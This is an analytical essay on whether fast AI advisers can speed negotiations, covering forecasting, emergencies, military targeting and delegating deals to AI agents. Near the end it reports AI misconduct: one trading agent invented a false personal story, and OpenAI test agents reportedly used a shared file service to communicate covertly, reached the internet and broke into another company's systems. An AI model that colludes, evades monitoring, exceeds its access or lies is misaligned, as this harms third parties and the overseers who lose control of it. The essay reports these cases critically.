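A negotiator usually has to predict what a small group of officials will do. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, simulated foreign-policy discussions with GPT-4o. Some groups decided together, while in others a leader decided after hearing from advisers. One experiment tested whether people think less of a proposal when it comes from an adversary. The simulated groups responded in the same direction as human groups in five of six comparisons. The simulations were less reliable on the size of the effect and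 on differences between individuals.

Those differences matter most when a treaty depends on one minister. A digital twin is a model built to answer questions as one particular person would. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a data set of 500 answers from each of 2,058 Americans. Twins built from this data correctly predicted about 72% of a person's answers to other questions. People don't always give the same answer twice, and the twins' accuracy was 88% of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers.

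Much of that accuracy comes from predicting how people in general answer. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) measured how well digital twins predict which people will score higher than others on a given question. The correlation was modest, similar to that between height and intelligence. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that a low average error often means only that the model's predictions are close to the population average. Such a model may therefore be bad at predicting unusual people, who probably include foreign ministers.

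A minister is also unlikely to fill in a 500-question survey for the other side. The adviser would have to work from speeches, votes and reports of past meetings, and ministers write many of their speeches to conceal what they would accept.

Predicting political events is a slightly different task, one at which AI has caught up with very good human forecasters. Epoch AI explains that ForecastBench, an ongoing test, uses questions from prediction markets and questions about public data. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, were still modestly ahead of AI. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* put several models level with them.

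Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores date from 2024 while the models keep improving. This is a fair objection to the comparison, but it doesn't make the models' forecasts any worse. That month the blogger Scott Alexander, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* on Astral Codex Ten, still rated the best people slightly ahead of the models and expected the gap to close within about six months.

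A more serious limit, for people and machines alike, is that even excellent forecasters can add little to a price that already reflects what the public knows. On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters can see the current market price. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous forum writer, found that 442 forecasters had done worse than that price by August and that none had reliably beaten it. Goel and colleagues found a few cases where GPT 5.5 was ahead of the market, including the Super Bowl and a Portuguese election, but it did poorly on the Grammy awards and a British by-election.

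### Simulating a whole exchange

An adviser that can predict one reply might try to predict the next ten instead of having the conversation, but each prediction depends on the ones before it. If the adviser gets each reply right with probability *p*, independently, it gets all *n* replies in an exchange right with probability *pⁿ*.

| Chance of predicting each reply | 2 rounds | 4 rounds | 6 rounds | 10 rounds |
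|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | 52% | 27% | 14% | 4% |
| 90% | 81% | 66% | 53% | 35% |
| 95% | 90% | 81% | 74% | 60% |
| 99% | 98% | 96% | 94% | 90% |

The first row uses the twins' accuracy on survey questions, which is only a rough stand-in for negotiation.

Real errors aren't independent. An adviser that correctly sees what a minister cares about may predict every reply correctly for that reason, so the odds can be better than in the table. An early mistake can also make the later predictions useless. Suppose the adviser expects the minister to object to the cost of a treaty, and spends three simulated rounds negotiating a cheaper version. If the minister objects to the inspections instead, those three rounds won't match the real negotiation.

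Waiting for each real reply stops prediction errors from building up. If an adviser predicts only the next reply, with 90% accuracy, its chance of error stays at 10% in every round. Simulation is therefore much better for choosing the next message than for replacing the exchange.

### Preparing for every reply

The adviser can also prepare for several replies without knowing which will come. If the other side could respond to each move in five ways, an exchange of four rounds could go 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 ways. A complete plan needs 5 answers after the first round, 25 after the second, 125 after the third and 625 after the fourth, or 780 in total.

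If each answer takes three days of human thought, the full plan takes a person 2,340 days and a fast adviser with *s* = 100 about 23 days. In an 11-day wait, the adviser could easily cover the first three rounds but not all of the fourth. Each further round takes five times as much work, so in the same time, an adviser a hundred times faster than a person can plan fewer than three rounds further ahead. With ten possible responses per round instead of five, it could plan only two rounds further.

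Most planning done while waiting for a reply saves only minutes. A fast adviser with nothing prepared needs 43 minutes to work out its answer after a reply arrives. Over four replies, having every answer ready would save it less than three hours in total, while the other side would still take 44 days to send them.

An adviser that has planned for several possible replies can save a whole round of correspondence only by using that plan before the reply arrives. One way is to include some of the alternatives in its letter. For example, a supplier can quote one price for delivery in May and another for September, and state which guarantees go with each. The buyer can then choose a complete deal without asking how a different date would change the terms.

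The adviser can't send the whole plan, though. At 100 words for each of the 625 paths, the other side would need more than four hours to read it. A letter covering only 16 paths might be short enough for somebody to read, and it would cover about 66% of exchanges if the two most likely responses cover 90% of cases in every round. But it would also reveal concessions that the principal might never have had to make.

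Planning ahead can also shorten delays on the principal's side. If the principal takes a day to approve each answer, approving the likely answers together at the start could save up to three days over four rounds. Walmart's buyers did something similar when they decided in advance which trades the company's chatbot could accept.

The principal can also act on a prediction before the reply comes. Suppose a company expects a city to decide in 11 days whether to approve its new warehouse. Hiring staff and ordering equipment now would earn the company an extra $110,000 if the city approves, but cancelling after a refusal would cost $500,000. Going ahead is worthwhile only if the chance of approval is above about 82%. A better forecast can therefore be valuable even though it doesn't make the city decide sooner.

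### Can thought replace a test?

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the best-known case for the value of extra thinking time, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the twenty-first century differs from the eleventh mainly because discoveries have had time to build on one another. Nobody could invent the transistor until somebody had discovered electricity and told others about it. Making each researcher think twice as fast might therefore double the speed of a chain of discoveries, which hiring twice as many researchers doesn't do.

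Yudkowsky's examples include a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov played against more than 50,000 people, who chose their moves by vote. They played far better together than any of them could have alone, but Kasparov won after four months. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that many minds don't add up to one powerful mind, though he notes that Kasparov read his opponents' online discussions during the game.

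If he is right, three years of continuous thought could produce a plan that a hundred people with 11 days each could not. One example might be a treaty in which every clause depends on the others.

Yudkowsky accepts that thinking isn't the bottleneck everywhere. Mathematicians need little except time to think, but astronomers who thought faster would still have to wait for a telescope. He suggests a rough test: if a laboratory shuts down at night so that its researchers can sleep, equipment probably isn't its bottleneck. A similar test for a negotiation is whether it would finish sooner if the principal's team worked through the night. It wouldn't if the team has already sent its offer and is waiting for a foreign government to reply.

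He replies that a fast AI would work on the bottleneck itself. He compares it to a "high-speed human civilization trapped in a box with slow Internet access", which would put great effort into finding quicker ways to affect the world. But even he doubts that faster hardware would be a key continuing factor in an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. He expects more from better algorithms.

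*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, develops the reply. It accepts that fast minds would sometimes have to wait for results, but argues that they could need far fewer tests. Engineers test software constantly because mistakes are easy to fix. They can't do that with a space probe, so they think much harder before launch and pack in as many experiments as they can.

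The page also suggests that a fast mind could skip testing its ten best guesses and build something that works whichever one is true. Its example is an early GPS satellite, which carried one clock setting that allowed for Einstein's theory of relativity and another that didn't.

Contracts can also let people go ahead without settling a disagreement. Two companies that disagree about next year's steel price, for example, can tie their own price to a published index. A good adviser would look everywhere for chances to use such clauses, and each one might save a round of negotiation.

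The method works only when one plan can suit all ten guesses, as when a satellite carries two clocks. A government can't publicly threaten a neighbour and apologise to it in the same week, and whichever it does first will change how the neighbour responds to the other.

A treaty needs consent as well as information. Astronomers took eight years to test Einstein's theory with new observations, but according to the page, this delayed little real progress because the theory was already well supported. Even if an adviser were equally sure that a minister would sign a treaty, its principal would have no treaty until the minister signed.

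Often the adviser can't be that sure, because the other side has information it lacks, such as what is in a buyer's private order book. Thinking for longer doesn't supply that information. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested models on short factual questions. GPT-5's score stayed at about 52% even when it used ten times as many reasoning tokens. Google's Gemini 2.5 models improved by a little over five percentage points, so longer thought can sometimes help a model recall what it already knows.

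Hidden information also makes the thinking harder. In Fog of War chess, a player may have to consider a billion possible positions, and reasoning fully about what each player knows about the other's knowledge can involve a billion times more. Obscuro keeps the computation manageable by examining a few hundred positions at a time and ignoring the most remote layers of "they know that we know".

Some outcomes are hard to predict because small differences grow. If an error in a forecast doubles every week, making the starting information 100 times more precise extends the forecast by less than seven weeks. Politics may behave like this when a result depends on a leak, an illness or a very close vote. Extra thought can't make the starting information more precise unless the adviser has overlooked something in it.

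Sometimes the other side hasn't decided yet. If a committee is evenly split and its decision depends on who turns up on Thursday, there is no answer for the adviser to discover. Three more years of thought wouldn't justify raising its forecast from 50% to 90%. A good argument may change the odds, but the adviser still has to send it to the committee and wait.

### Errors in long, isolated thought

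Thinking for a long time without correction can also make advice worse. Gwern worried that this would happen to the people in the time chamber, and it may also happen to an AI that reasons like a person.

Goel and colleagues saw signs of this in their forecasting agents. Some models treated their own earlier notes as established facts and then made overconfident mistakes. In another test, every agent started with the forecasts of the weakest one. None recovered enough to do better than making no forecast at all, although they could see from the results that they were scoring badly. These agents received news every simulated day, while an adviser at *s* = 100 has more than three months of thinking time between one morning's news and the next.

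Even a careful adviser could base its plan on a false assumption. Suppose it adopts one false assumption in every 100 days of thought and later catches nine out of ten. An 11-day wait gives it 1,100 days of thought, in which it would adopt about 11 false assumptions. The chance that at least one survives is about two-thirds, and by then the adviser may have built much of its plan on it.

Deleting the adviser's notes isn't a good solution. Goel and colleagues tested three models without memory, and all three made worse forecasts than they did with it, partly because their notes had kept them from overreacting to weak evidence.

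Running several copies may help if they work separately. When three copies of a DeepSeek model could see their combined forecast, they moved towards it, even though the scoring rewarded them for being different. The forecasts of copies that worked alone diverged. If five isolated copies start with the same facts and recommend five different treaties, the principal knows that the facts don't settle the matter. Agreement between copies is much weaker evidence if they have read one another's notes.

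Copies of the adviser can share a blind spot even if they work in isolation. The Go programs in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* became stronger than any person largely by playing against themselves, but still lost to opponents trained to find their weaknesses. An adviser that rehearses a negotiation only against its own idea of the minister could be similarly unprepared for the real one.

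A principal can guard against some of this by asking for a one-page list of each plan's assumptions before the next letter goes out. Someone who knows the minister could read it in a couple of minutes and might spot a wrong assumption.

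## Emergencies and unilateral moves

An adviser usually has to wait for others to respond to its move, however good the move is. How long it waits depends partly on urgency. Institutions that normally take months or years to decide can do so within days when they fear that delay will be worse than a bad decision. Some moves don't require a response.

### Three fast decisions

Large banks often need more than a year to merge. The American bank Capital One announced its purchase of Discover, a credit-card company, in February 2024 and completed it in May 2025. By contrast, UBS agreed to buy its failing Swiss rival Credit Suisse over a single weekend in March 2023. The Swiss government used emergency powers to skip the shareholder votes at both banks, and the regulator cancelled about 16 billion francs of Credit Suisse bonds. In October 2025 a Swiss court ruled the cancellation unlawful, and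 the regulator appealed. After the agreement, UBS still needed 12 weeks to take legal ownership and then years to combine the two banks' computer systems.

During the 2008 financial crisis, the US Congress took 13 days to pass a $700 billion rescue. The Treasury sent it a three-page proposal on 20 September, and President George W. Bush signed a much longer law on 3 October. By comparison, the Dodd–Frank Act, which rewrote financial regulation after the crisis, took 13 months from the government's plan to signing. Congress held hearings on the rescue, but its committees skipped their usual line-by-line work on the text. The House of Representatives rejected the first version, share prices fell by almost 9% that day, and a revised version passed four days later. The government had asked for the money to buy bad mortgage assets. Less than two weeks after the signing, it announced it would buy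 shares in banks instead, which the law's broad wording allowed.

The Cuban missile crisis lasted thirteen days in October 1962, from the morning President John F. Kennedy learned of Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba until the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove them. The same two governments later took two and a half years to negotiate their first limits on long-range nuclear weapons. Kennedy saved time by consulting few people. According to Hot Air's *When daily intelligence briefings prevented a nuclear war* (2016), he kept the heads of the armed forces out of many hours of discussion. He also secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey without asking Turkey first. Khrushchev didn't consult Cuba's leader, Fidel Castro, who then refused to let inspectors in, so the Americans had to count the missiles from the air as Soviet ships carried them away.

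Slow messages took up some of the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis. One of Khrushchev's letters took nearly 12 hours to reach Kennedy in full, and Moscow radio broadcast his final answer to save time. The following June, the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter line.

These institutions sped up because events set a deadline, not because an adviser thought faster. The Swiss had to finish before markets opened on Monday, and Kennedy wanted to act before the missiles were ready to fire. An adviser can invent deadlines, but counterparts will stop believing them if it does so often. Emergencies also take attention away from other work, and although a government can drop that work for one crisis, it can't do so for ten at once.

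A fast adviser becomes more valuable when counterparts hurry. If each reply in the ten-round negotiation takes one day instead of 11, human advisers who think for three days per round need 40 days, while an adviser at *s* = 100 needs 10.3. That is almost four times as fast, compared with 1.27 times when replies were slow. The advantage shrinks if the human team hurries too. With half a day of thinking per round, the team finishes in 15 days.

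### What haste costs

If the Cuban missile crisis had run ten times faster, President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, would have had less than an hour to talk his submarine's captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. The paper also quotes Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and adviser, who thought a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

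Robert Kennedy's memoir isn't always reliable. It describes a tense confrontation at sea when the Soviet ships had already stopped or turned round. But his guess about a 24-hour decision is plausible, because the president chose a blockade only after days of argument. CFR, an American foreign-policy institute, notes that he had initially favoured air strikes.

A fast adviser might have reduced this risk. The United States Institute of Peace mentions 43 hours of tapes of Kennedy and his closest advisers during the crisis. At *s* = 100, a group of AI advisers could hold a discussion of that length in 26 minutes and present the case for a blockade on the first morning. It is less clear that the president would have accepted it that morning. The AI advisers also could not have worked out by thought alone that Cuba held about four times as many Soviet troops as American intelligence believed,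 as well as nuclear weapons for use against an invasion.

Fast decisions can be well informed. Kathleen Eisenhardt's *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (1989) studied the top managers of eight computer companies. The fast teams made major decisions in less than about four months, while the slow ones took at least six and often more than a year. The fast teams used more information about current operations than the slow teams did and compared more options, several at a time. They tried to agree, but if they couldn't, the chief executive and the manager most affected decided. Slow teams waited for agreement or for an outside event to force a choice.

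The fast companies also performed better, though eight companies are too few to show that speed was the reason. If Eisenhardt is right, a fast adviser could provide current figures and a good list of options, two of the things quick teams rely on. The managers would still have to accept a rule for settling disagreements.

Rushing a counterpart can backfire. In *Bargaining under Time Pressure in an Experimental Ultimatum Game*, Sutter, Kocher and Strauss (2003) had one player propose a split of some money. If the other player refused, both got nothing. Players with 10 seconds to answer refused more offers than players with 100 seconds, although the difference disappeared with practice. In an experiment by Carnevale and Lawler (1986), time pressure caused more failed negotiations and worse deals when negotiators cared only about their own results, but did no harm when they aimed to cooperate.

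Rewards for speed may work better than deadlines. In Kocher and Sutter's *Time Is Money* (2006), people did worse at a strategic guessing game under time pressure. But when quick answers earned more money, players under time pressure answered sooner without guessing any worse. A supplier might therefore offer a small discount for signing by Friday instead of threatening to withdraw the offer. These were small laboratory games, and a cabinet can't hurry as easily as one student. Still, a refusal that adds another 11-day round would cancel the time saved by several quick replies.

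### Two weeks to assess, years to replace

An emergency may shorten the decision but not the work that follows. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography, a family of methods for protecting data against future quantum computers. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that an internal version of Anthropic's AI model Claude had found the results. The main one is a new quantum attack on the kind of mathematics behind two American encryption standards.

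Members of an expert panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), received the results on 16 November. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) appeared two weeks later, on the day the findings were published. It found that the new attack poses no practical danger to the standards at present, because it needs vastly more computation than older attacks that were already far out of reach. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few. The panel used AI models to help improve the attack and estimate how much computation it needs. By 3 December NIST (2026), the American standards agency, had also assessed the results and said it remained confident in its standards.

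Both bodies advised organisations to keep replacing their older encryption, which future quantum computers could break much more easily. That takes far longer than checking a proof. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024) estimates that getting from a new standard to full use can take 10 to 20 years. Companies have to build the new method into products, which customers then have to buy and fit into their systems. A single application may depend on a network protocol, a software library and a security chip that all need updating. The panel's two weeks are less than half a percent of even the shorter estimate.

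Governments can demand a faster change to quantum-resistant encryption. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that an executive order issued in 2026 moved the deadline for federal agencies from 2035 to 2030. On 2 December the National Security Agency told operators of national security systems to speed up immediately. But the agency's advice is a list of six steps, beginning with an inventory of the cryptography in use (R Street Institute, *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?*, 2026). Meanwhile, organisations keep buying equipment, some of which may be impossible to secure later, according to *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

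Abandoning a method that nobody uses yet is much easier. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. HAWK's designers withdrew it 17 hours after the attack became public, according to qtonicquantum, a security vendor's newsletter. They had known about the attack since June, so the 17 hours didn't include the time they needed to check it. Because HAWK was only a candidate for a standard, nobody had to replace any equipment.

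CIRG also recommends building systems that let operators quickly swap one cryptographic method for another. This would shorten the next replacement more than faster mathematics would.

### Moves that need no consent

Many plans mix unilateral moves with consent-requiring ones, which work only if someone else agrees.

| Move | What one side can do alone | What depends on others |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Draft it, or leave an existing one if its terms allow | Signing and ratifying it |
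| Price cut | Charge the new price tonight | Whether customers buy more and rivals cut their prices too |
| Lawsuit | File it, which obliges the defendant to respond | A judgment or a settlement |
| Territorial seizure | Occupy the land | Whether the victim fights back and other countries recognise the change |

A country needs other countries' agreement to join a treaty but can often leave without it. In December 2001 the United States gave six months' notice that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and Russia had no power to stop it.

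A lawsuit can penalise the other side for responding slowly. In American federal courts, a defendant usually has 21 days to respond after receiving the claim, and may lose by default if it misses the deadline. A fast adviser could prepare twenty detailed claims overnight, while the defendant's lawyers might need weeks to answer each one. But the adviser can't make the judge decide faster, and a judge who thinks the claims are a tactic may dismiss them or penalise the party that filed them.

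The clearest advantage comes from a *fait accompli*, in which one side changes the situation before its opponent can prevent it. The opponent must then accept the loss or take the risk of reversing it. In *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017), the political scientist Dan Altman counted 112 such seizures of territory since 1918, but only 13 cases in which a public threat persuaded a state to give up territory. These counts exclude failed attempts, so they don't show how often either method works. Altman argues that the attacker usually takes a piece small enough that the victim would rather lose it than fight.

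Argentina's unilateral seizure of the Falkland Islands on 2 April 1982 failed. The first British warships sailed three days later, and the Argentine forces on the islands surrendered on 14 June. Britain was too slow to prevent the seizure but had time to reverse it. A fast adviser would have helped Argentina little by planning the landing sooner, but it might have helped more by predicting that Britain would fight.

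Governments also use this method on their own citizens and agencies, as when the White House council rescinded its environmental regulations by interim rule. Anyone who objected then had to get a rule reversed instead of stopping a proposal.

### Acting before a rival can respond

The American fighter pilot John Boyd gave the best-known account of why speed matters against an opponent. He described combat as a loop in which each side observes what is happening, orients itself by working out what it means, decides and acts. A pilot who goes round the loop faster changes the situation before the opponent's last decision takes effect, so the opponent keeps responding to conditions that no longer exist.

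The formula for out-of-date decisions shows how large this effect could be. If the right response changes every 40 days and an army needs eight days to decide and act, its decisions are out of date 20% of the time. If a faster opponent makes the right response change every 10 days, that rises to 80%.

Jim Storr, a former British army officer, argued in 2001 that armies don't work in loops like this. Planning and carrying out a division's operation would take at least 36 hours if each step had to wait for the one before, but divisions had reacted much faster in practice. Storr thinks this is because they observe and act continuously and make decisions only now and then. Frans Osinga, in *Science, Strategy and War* (2007), defends Boyd but thinks many readers have overrated speed. Osinga reads Boyd as caring more about orientation, because someone who misunderstands the situation gains nothing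 by acting on the mistake sooner.

The idea also doesn't fit negotiation well. If a negotiator changes an offer before the other side can reply, the reply will address the old offer, and the two sides will need another round.

Businesses respond to rivals' moves at very different speeds. Chen, Smith and Grimm (1992) found that American airlines responded less often and more slowly to competitors' moves that took a lot of work to carry out. A price cut takes little work, so it is among the easiest moves to make and to match. Steenkamp and colleagues (2005) studied four years of price promotions and advertising in more than 400 types of Dutch consumer goods, and found that rivals most often didn't respond at all.

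A company that can always respond faster may weaken competition. Brown and MacKay's *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023) followed five online shops that sold allergy medicines. Some could change their prices every hour, others only once a day or once a week. The faster shops responded to the slower ones' prices and charged less. In the paper's model, a slow shop has little reason to cut its price, because it knows a fast rival will undercut it within hours. Both shops then charge more than they would if their software were equally fast, which benefits the fast shop.

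### Faster targeting in Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American forces in the region, said in March that AI tools let leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". This is very close to Boyd's idea, and it describes a unilateral move, because an air strike doesn't need the enemy's approval.

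One of those tools was the Maven Smart System, software built mainly by Palantir. It combines data from satellites, drones and other sources on one map. AI marks possible targets for people to check, and the software then suggests which weapons could hit each one. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as was possible before it existed. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven had matched an Iraq war targeting team of more than 2,000.

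Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the project, said people used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analysing it. By Amdahl's law, gathering the data instantly would make the whole job up to 33 times faster. But it wouldn't improve the analysis or reveal that a record was years out of date.

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*. Al-Monitor (2026) cites media reports that the school building had once been part of a military complex.

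The causes remain in dispute, and by 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings. O'Connor cites press reports, based on accounts from American officials, that blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that also mentioned staff cuts. Erfan adds that the military had weakened its civilian-protection office and used AI for work that once took analysts hours. Erfan's newsletter is openly partisan, but Torpey also says Bloomberg's sources blamed a series of preventable failures. heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports an analysis that blamed old data and the targeting process, and says that a chatbot such as Claude apparently did not play a decisive part in choosing the target.

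Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). By November its sales pitch emphasised civilian protection, as TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes.

CSIS says Maven can speed up targeting decisions without making them less rigorous. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that people have very little time to review the intelligence and that "mistakes will be made". Checking capacity has to grow with the number of targets. If each target needs an hour of a person's attention, 1,000 targets a day would keep 42 people busy around the clock. Planners had probably examined many of the first day's targets before the war, but those early checks don't help if nobody looks again for changes.

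Even if Maven doesn't raise the error rate, faster targeting can cause more mistakes before anyone corrects the problem. Suppose one strike in 500 relies on a dangerously old record, and investigators need three days to discover the pattern. The expected number of mistakes in those three days is 0.6 at 100 strikes a day and six at 1,000. Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that mistakes often came from assumptions nobody challenged, and that AI could speed up such errors if it simply copied existing military tasks. He thought the biggest risk was that nobody would check the results afterwards.

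Faster targeting also hasn't ended the war. The United States can bomb targets without Iran's consent, but it needs that consent for a peace agreement. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the Pentagon that the target list was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still attacking American forces in late November.

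## Handing replies and approvals to AI

Slow counterparts limit a fast adviser only while people handle the replies and approvals. A company or even a ministry could let an AI agent reply for it. Walmart used a chatbot to negotiate its side of supplier contracts, and the suppliers' staff then accounted for nearly all of the 11 days that negotiations took. If the suppliers had used agents too, most of those negotiations could have ended the same day.

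### A market where nobody signed off

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested what happens when both buyer and seller delegate to AI. For a week in December 2025, 69 employees in its San Francisco office had Claude agents trade their belongings for them, with a budget of $100 each. Claude first interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy or sell, at what price, and what style their agent should use. The agents then posted offers on the office messaging system, haggled and closed deals without asking anyone for approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the owners met afterwards to hand over the goods.

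So people still spent time at both ends of the process. The interviews took at most 11.5 hours altogether, or less than four minutes per deal. The interviews also left gaps in what the agents knew. One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. He would have caught the mistake in seconds if the agent had asked him.

Anthropic also ran three copies of the market that led to no real exchanges. In two of them, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. On average, Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers for the same item, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. The median price was only $12. The same person sold the same buyer a broken folding bike for $65 when represented by Opus and $38 when represented by Haiku.

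The participants hardly noticed the weaker bargaining. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's set of deals and 11 preferred Haiku's. They rated the two models' deals equally fair. A final sign-off would have caught the second snowboard but probably not the weak bargaining, because each deal looked reasonable by itself. A principal could check for weak bargaining by having two different agents negotiate practice versions of the same deal.

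Bargaining over a treaty or a merger differs from these trades in almost every way. The traders were colleagues who had volunteered, the average item cost about $20, and hardly any deal bound anyone beyond the handover. Nobody needed a board's approval or had much reason to cheat. One agent made up a story about moving into a new home. That did no harm in a chat about borrowing a dog, but a false statement in a merger negotiation can lead to a lawsuit. Anthropic doesn't recommend using agents in the real world without any human checks.

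Other evidence from 2026 is mixed. Agents settled Liang and Xu's simple contracts in a few rounds, but the agents that stood in for absent users on Habermolt gave opinions that were too alike. Agents can also cooperate against their owners' wishes. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), agents that were supposed to work separately during a security test at OpenAI in July used a shared file service as a message board. They also reached the internet and broke into another company's systems. A principal whose agent bargains with another agent needs to know that the two aren't also communicating elsewhere.

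### Who has to delegate

The ten-round negotiation shows how much time is at stake. Suppose the counterpart spends all 11 of its days per round reading, thinking and approving, and an agent with *s* = 100 could do all of that work. Suppose also that the principal takes a day per move if it insists on approving each one.

| Who decides | Total time |
|---|---|
| The principal approves each move, and the counterpart's staff reply | 120.2 days |
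| The principal's agent acts alone, and the counterpart's staff reply | 110.3 days |
| The principal approves each move, and the counterpart's agent replies | 11.3 days |
| Agents act alone on both sides | 1.4 days |
| Agents agree a text, and people on both sides then take 11 days to approve it | 12.4 days |

A principal that stops approving moves cuts the time taken by only 8% if the other side still relies on people, but by 88% if the other side has already delegated to AI. One side therefore can't get the larger saving alone.

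People can also keep the final decision and still save most of the time. With one approval at the end, the negotiation takes 12.4 days instead of 140. Even if people reject half of the texts and the agents have to start again each time, it takes 25 days on average.

These figures leave out strategic delay, which faster bargaining may not shorten.

### Why competition removes people

An 11-day final review adds about 8% to a negotiation that takes 140 days. When AI agents do the bargaining much faster, the same review takes up 89% of the total time. Gwern argues in a footnote to *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* that as software gets faster, the human share of the time approaches 100%, so replacing the human becomes the only way left to go faster.

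*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, also by Gwern, applies this to AI systems that only give advice. If a person accounts for half of the delay in a trading firm's decisions, better software can at most double the firm's speed. A rival without that person has no such limit. A firm may even do better by replacing people with an AI that has worse judgement, if the AI is fast or cheap enough. Gwern's example of the danger is Knight Capital, an American trading firm whose faulty software lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes in 2012. Firms in that business can't have people check each trade, so people are slow to find faults.

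Another of Gwern's examples is "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, more and more games were decided by human mistakes, some as simple as clicking on the wrong square. People now mainly prepare openings for the program to play.

Chess suits the argument because a player contributes only moves. In a treaty, the other side wants the government's consent, so a program that produced a signature faster without that consent would be worthless. The argument also depends on competition. A trading firm that keeps people in its decisions loses money to one that doesn't, but Congress has no rival that could pass American laws faster. The pressure to remove people is strongest where many firms do similar work and customers can easily switch between them.

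Competition between countries can indirectly push governments to hand decisions to AI. A country that takes four years to issue permits may lose factories to one that takes four months, and an army that expects its enemy to automate has a reason to automate first. The US military's Maven system already identifies possible targets faster than people can examine them carefully.

Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the change, but thinks "the pressure will always be there".

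### What keeps people involved

The law prevents some delegation outright. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors must be human beings, and a merger needs the board's approval. An American treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. Computer programs can make ordinary contracts, however. Most American states have a law, drafted in 1999, under which two programs can form a binding contract even if no person has looked at it. Despite this, Anthropic wrote that legal frameworks for AI models that make deals for people "simply don't exist yet". The law is much less clear about what happens when an agent does something its owner never intended.

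A legal requirement for human approval doesn't guarantee that anyone will read what they approve. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists what a human reviewer needs for real control: usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene and a way to change the outcome. A director with an hour to read a 300-page merger agreement has the authority but not the time. Competition could therefore turn the board's vote into a formality, even if the vote is still required.

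Liability gives companies a stronger reason to keep people involved. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Companies that have to pay for their AI agents' mistakes will want people to check decisions where a mistake would be expensive. Suppose a final review delays a contract by 11 days, at a cost of $10,000 a day, and has a 1% chance of catching a $50 million mistake. The review costs $110,000 and saves $500,000 on average. If the worst mistake would cost $1,000, the same review saves an average of $10, and the company will drop it.

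The agent's developer may also be liable. Amodei argues that AI companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with safety laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but thinks liability alone can't ensure safety because it doesn't give companies the right incentives. For instance, if a loss is too big for any company to pay, the threat of a lawsuit won't make companies careful enough.

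Trust may be a weaker barrier than it looks. After the office market, 46% of Anthropic's participants said they would pay for such a service, although some had unknowingly got worse deals. They worked for an AI company, so other people may be more cautious. But caution can be easy to overcome. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) found that people were much more willing to rely on an imperfect forecasting program if they could adjust its answers, even slightly.

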